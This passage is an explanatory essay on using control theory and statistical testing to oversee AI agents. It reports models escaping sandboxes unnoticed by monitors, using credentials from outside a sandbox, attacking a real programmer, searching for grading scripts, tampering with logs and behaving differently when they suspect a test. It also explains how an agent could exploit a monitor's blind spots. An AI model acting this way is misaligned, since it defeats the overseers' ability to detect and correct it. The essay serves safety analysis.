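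Consistency tests and fallbacks carry over better. If an agent reports that all tests passed and the log contains no test command, the monitor can reject the report without a theory of the agent. Stopping a software agent is also usually safer than stopping an aircraft's engines. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database, for example, may not be safe, so someone has to work out in advance where the agent can safely stop.

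### Language models that set targets for a machine

Control theory applies most directly when a language model is one component of a physical machine. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which the model chooses a goal, such as a car's target speed, every few seconds or minutes, and a fast conventional controller carries it out. Engineers can then treat the model's slowness as a delay and a failed request as a lost message, and they have decades of theory for both.

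Du and Chan treat a wrong answer as a disturbance. They write the model's output as the ideal value plus an error δ, and assume that the probability of an error larger than ε is at most β(ε). For example, a model might set a car's target speed. If the controller changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.5 metres per second squared for each metre per second of target speed, an error of 4 metres per second changes the acceleration by at most 2 metres per second squared. If β(4) is 1 per cent, the change stays within that limit for at least 99 per cent of the model's answers.

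Nobody has established β for these systems in general, so Du and Chan call their stability result a design template rather than a theorem. They report that surveys of several fields also lack a bound on the language model's error and a stability analysis built on it.

A safety filter between the model and the brakes does not need β, the bound on the model's error, because it has to keep the car away from the wall whatever speed the model requests. β matters for whether the car also does something useful. For a task such as summarising a contract fairly, δ cannot even be defined, since there is no ideal number to subtract.

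### Barrier functions inside language models

Some researchers apply barrier functions to the language model's own computation. While writing, a model calculates a long list of internal numbers for each *token* (a word or part of a word), called the *hidden state*. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train a classifier b that should be positive for hidden states from safe answers and negative for those from unsafe ones. They then use b as the barrier function. If the next hidden state would score below zero, their method changes it as little as possible while requiring

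∇b·u ≥ −αb,

where u is the change from the previous hidden state. With a score of −0.2 and an α of 0.5, the change must raise the score by about 0.1. The method can also merge several classifiers, such as one for harm and one for privacy, into a single function that is positive only when all of them are.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on four families of models against ten kinds of attack meant to produce harmful answers. It substantially reduced the attacks' success rate and preserved the models' general abilities. It also steered 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method. The classifier has evidently learned something relevant to the text that follows.

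The car's filter had to estimate the state, but here the computer running the model has the hidden state exactly, so x̂ equals x. The uncertainty is in the classifier b, which is learned from examples and may be wrong about which states are unsafe, whereas the engineers who built the car's filter wrote h themselves. The theorem guarantees that the classifier's score stays above zero, and Tran and colleagues state that the safety guarantee depends on the classifier capturing the intended safety property.

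We can expect errors in b for two reasons. The training labels apply to whole answers, so the harmless opening words of an unsafe answer also count as unsafe. The filter also pushes the hidden state in the direction that raises the score fastest, and the classifier could be wrong in that direction. The attack tests suggest that the text usually improves as the score rises, but they don't establish a limit on how far the two can diverge.

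Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin. An ordinary barrier function allows text to come arbitrarily close to the limit on toxicity. They define h as the limit minus the toxicity score, and use the function

V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without bound as h falls towards ε. Keeping V finite keeps h above ε. The proof requires a smooth classifier, so a developer may have to replace the real one with a smooth approximation. If the two never differ by more than η, a margin of ε for the approximation leaves a margin of ε − η for the real classifier. With a toxicity limit of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and an η of 0.05, the real classifier's score stays at or below 0.45.

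This is the same calculation as adding 2 metres a second to a speedometer reading. But η is only the difference between two programs, so a full guarantee would also need a limit on the difference between the classifier's score and how toxic the text really is. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees concern an idealised model and a score, not the behaviour of a deployed language model. The idealised model treats the network's layers as continuous time and leaves out the random choice of words. Their simulations used a small network.

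### Proofs about the actions an agent can take

A developer can avoid estimating the agent's state by proving that the software carrying out the agent's requests obeys a policy, whatever those requests are. Moon and Varshney (2026) give such a proof in *Containment Verification*, assuming only that the agent returns an action from a fixed set of types, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

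The proof has two parts. The first shows that a simplified version of the software obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. The second shows that each step of the real software matches a step of the simplified version, so any run of the real software corresponds to a safe run of the simplified version. A program called Dafny checks the proof. Moon and Varshney used language models to help write the proof, and applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents.

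Like the Baheri and Wei certificate, this guarantee still holds if the language model is replaced, but it uses no probabilities or logs of past runs. The software doesn't have to infer which action the agent chose, because it carries out the action itself.

If the policy allows emails only to company addresses, the proof guarantees that the agent cannot email anyone else through this software, however capable or malicious it is. The agent could still tell a manager by email that the tests passed when they never ran. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from the method's scope because a rule about them would depend on what the words mean. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to read salary files and post to a company forum can publish the salaries, unless a rule tracks what it has read.

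The guarantee also assumes that every outside effect passes through the verified software. A flaw in the operating system could break this assumption, and Moon and Varshney cite one in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. An ordinary oversight can break it too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats for eleven months, so their accuracy made no difference there.

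Moon and Varshney rank their universal guarantee above the empirical evidence from chain-of-thought monitoring. Their guarantee does cover more cases, but the two address different dangers. For example, a universal guarantee about email addresses doesn't help a company that is worried about false reports.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove more than this. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, combines three components:

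- a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, for the specification in that world model.

In principle, a specification could forbid harm to people instead of forbidding particular commands. The world model would then have to predict which actions lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to include every potential effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the range of possible effects where it cannot be exact.

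The result is conditional in the same way as the racing car's safety theorem, which did not cover the slippery track. Engineers could allow for a range of friction values for the car, but nobody knows how to write down a range of models that is sure to include the real world for an agent that negotiates with people or runs part of a company. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a distribution over several world models, which helps if at least one of them is close to the truth.

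Proponents of safety guarantees argue that testing alone cannot give high assurance, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced failures to under 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for developing theory, but bridge engineers could measure the strength of steel and had equations for the loads. The proposal is therefore most convincing for AI systems with a narrow task in a well-understood setting.

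### Why a detection rate is not an error bound

Without a theory of the agent, developers rely on tests. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which is the highest failure rate that the trials leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1 per cent. A limit of one in a million needs about three million trials, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6 in a million.

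Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without help, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This formula gives only 63 per cent confidence in that limit. The limit at 95 per cent confidence is three per million miles. They also warn that the conclusion may not hold if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive.

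Three million trials of a software system would take only 50 hours at a minute each, with a thousand running in parallel. It is harder to make the trials independent and realistic. Three million small variations on a hundred scenarios may reveal little more than the hundred scenarios would.

The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

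That is a thorough search, but its size is little evidence of how often it misses an incident. The evidence for its miss rate is that it found all four known cases. Even if those cases were independent, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 per cent. UK AISI therefore treats its own monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds, even though it tested the monitor on cases that people had identified by hand.

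A detection rate is also an average over the attacks the testers chose. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one monitor missed 0.2 per cent or 23 per cent of attacks, depending on how researchers had prepared the test cases.

The rate can also change with the model. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's latest results, describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what they can access. The monitor had access only to their actions. When a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. A company that had tested its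 monitor only on last year's models would have been far too confident about this one. Even so, the monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

No test can exclude a system that behaves well until it has passed. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates what such a system could do if testers approve it permanently and then stop checking. Suppose they approve a normal system 95 per cent of the time, and approval covers 1,000 tasks. If the failure rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent after approval, the expected number of extra failures is

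1,000 × (0.10 − 0.01) × 0.95 = 85.5.

A stricter test does not reduce this number if normal systems still pass equally often. Stricter tests also need many trials. In one of Singh's examples, where the reference failure rate is 45 per cent, ruling out a rate of 46 per cent takes about 23,000 trials.

Singh finds that continued checking helps, provided the monitor can withdraw approval. In an experiment with an attacker that knew the monitor's rule, this checking cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, although the agent also completed fewer tasks. A control engineer would call this feedback. The car's observer also corrects its estimate with every reading instead of relying on a calibration made when the car was sold.

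### Models that suspect a test

A system's tests are misleading if it behaves differently when it suspects that it is being tested, even if it has no plan to pass them and then misbehave. Conformal prediction requires test runs and real use to be exchangeable, and in this case they are not.

In 96 per cent of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, though it did not necessarily conclude that it was. Anthropic's own assessment raised a similar concern. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. It also said more often than other recent Claude models did that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

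Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 5 per cent when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of test runs, the measured rate is

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% ≈ 0.3%.

If it is suspicious in only 20 per cent of real tasks, the rate of misbehaviour there is about 4 per cent, or 14 times as high. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for Mythos 5.2.

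Testers could try to use only runs in which the model expresses no suspicion. Out of 1,000 runs, that would leave about 40, and even if none contained a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate would be about 7 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 75 million runs instead of three million. A model may also be suspicious without writing it down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent.

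Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they think they are being tested or monitored. Hobbhahn, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote markedly less reasoning after researchers told them they were being monitored.

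A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Test results can therefore understate or overstate the risk, so testers cannot treat them as a lower bound. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real programmer while reasoning that its targets were simulated. Believing that the situation was unreal may have made the model behave worse.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models did better in replays of the incident. The two explanations, better training and awareness of being evaluated, predict the same test results but different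 behaviour in real use.

### Would anyone have noticed a higher risk?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. It argued, among other things, that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that an unknown, severe and pervasive fault was very unlikely. It listed as limitations that the models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise evaluations more often, than the company believed.

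METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

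This last point is the question engineers ask about observability, which is whether the readings would have been different if the state had been different. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and uses an assessment that returns "low" in 95 per cent of cases where the risk is low. If it also returns "low" in 80 per cent of cases where the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the assessor's estimate only to 17 per cent. If it returns "low" in just 10 per cent of high-risk cases, the same published conclusion is much stronger evidence and reduces the estimate to under 3 per cent.

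Relying on the models' limited abilities requires measuring those limits. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to measure them for Mythos 5, but the model did too well for the tasks to give an upper limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment also relied on trends and on information from Anthropic.

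Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a later assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But in the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but outside readers have to take them on trust, like readings from a sensor they cannot inspect.

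### Is an AI agent a machine with bounded noise?

Du and Chan think existing tools from control theory apply directly to language models in control loops, once someone supplies the error bound. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict. Even without a proof, this discipline has strong practical value because it makes a developer write down which record the monitor uses, how wrong that record can be and what happens when it fails. Asking whether all traffic passed through Anthropic's classifiers could have revealed the gap without any mathematics.

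The main objection to applying estimation theory to AI oversight is that an agent can form a model of its monitor. Radar noise does not grow where a car's filter is weak, but an agent that knows what its monitor overlooks can choose exactly those actions. Hobbhahn describes models that searched for the grading script during tests and reasoned about what the grader would reward. For such an agent, the error depends on the monitor's design, so an error bound measured earlier may not hold once the agent learns how the monitor works.

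Control theory's theorems on secure estimation allow for errors caused by a deliberate attacker, but they limit how many sensors the attacker controls. That limit is harder to justify for an AI agent than for a power grid, because the agent writes its own chain of thought and chooses the actions that appear in the log. Records kept by separate software are safer, as long as the agent cannot edit them. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own activity, though METR found no evidence that any had succeeded in altering their reasoning.

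Both sides can therefore accept proofs about the software boundary, which hold even if the agent knows everything about its monitor. They disagree about harm done through permitted actions, such as a false report or subtly faulty code, where the monitor has to judge what an action means.

For this kind of harm, Du and Chan's approach requires a limit on the model's error and a proof that uses that limit. A developer could make the limit persuasive by publishing it before releasing a new model, then counting the errors in real use. If the limit held for several models in succession, including after agents had learned about the monitor, it would start to resemble a speedometer's tolerance. The developer would need a more reliable way to find errors than the monitor itself, such as expert review of a random sample.

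Sceptics of behavioural tests want to see inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) asks for outside evaluators to have access to internal values, so that they can detect unwritten suspicion of being tested and alter those values to see how behaviour changes. If a model behaved equally well with its suspicion raised and lowered, test results would be much better evidence of how it behaves in real use. Researchers would first have to show that they had changed the suspicion itself, not just the model's tendency to mention it. They could check this on a model trained to recognise tests by a planted cue, much as hint tests use a cue that the researchers control. A method that works on a planted cue may still fail on suspicion that arises in ordinary training, just as the probe for planted faults failed on misleading answers.
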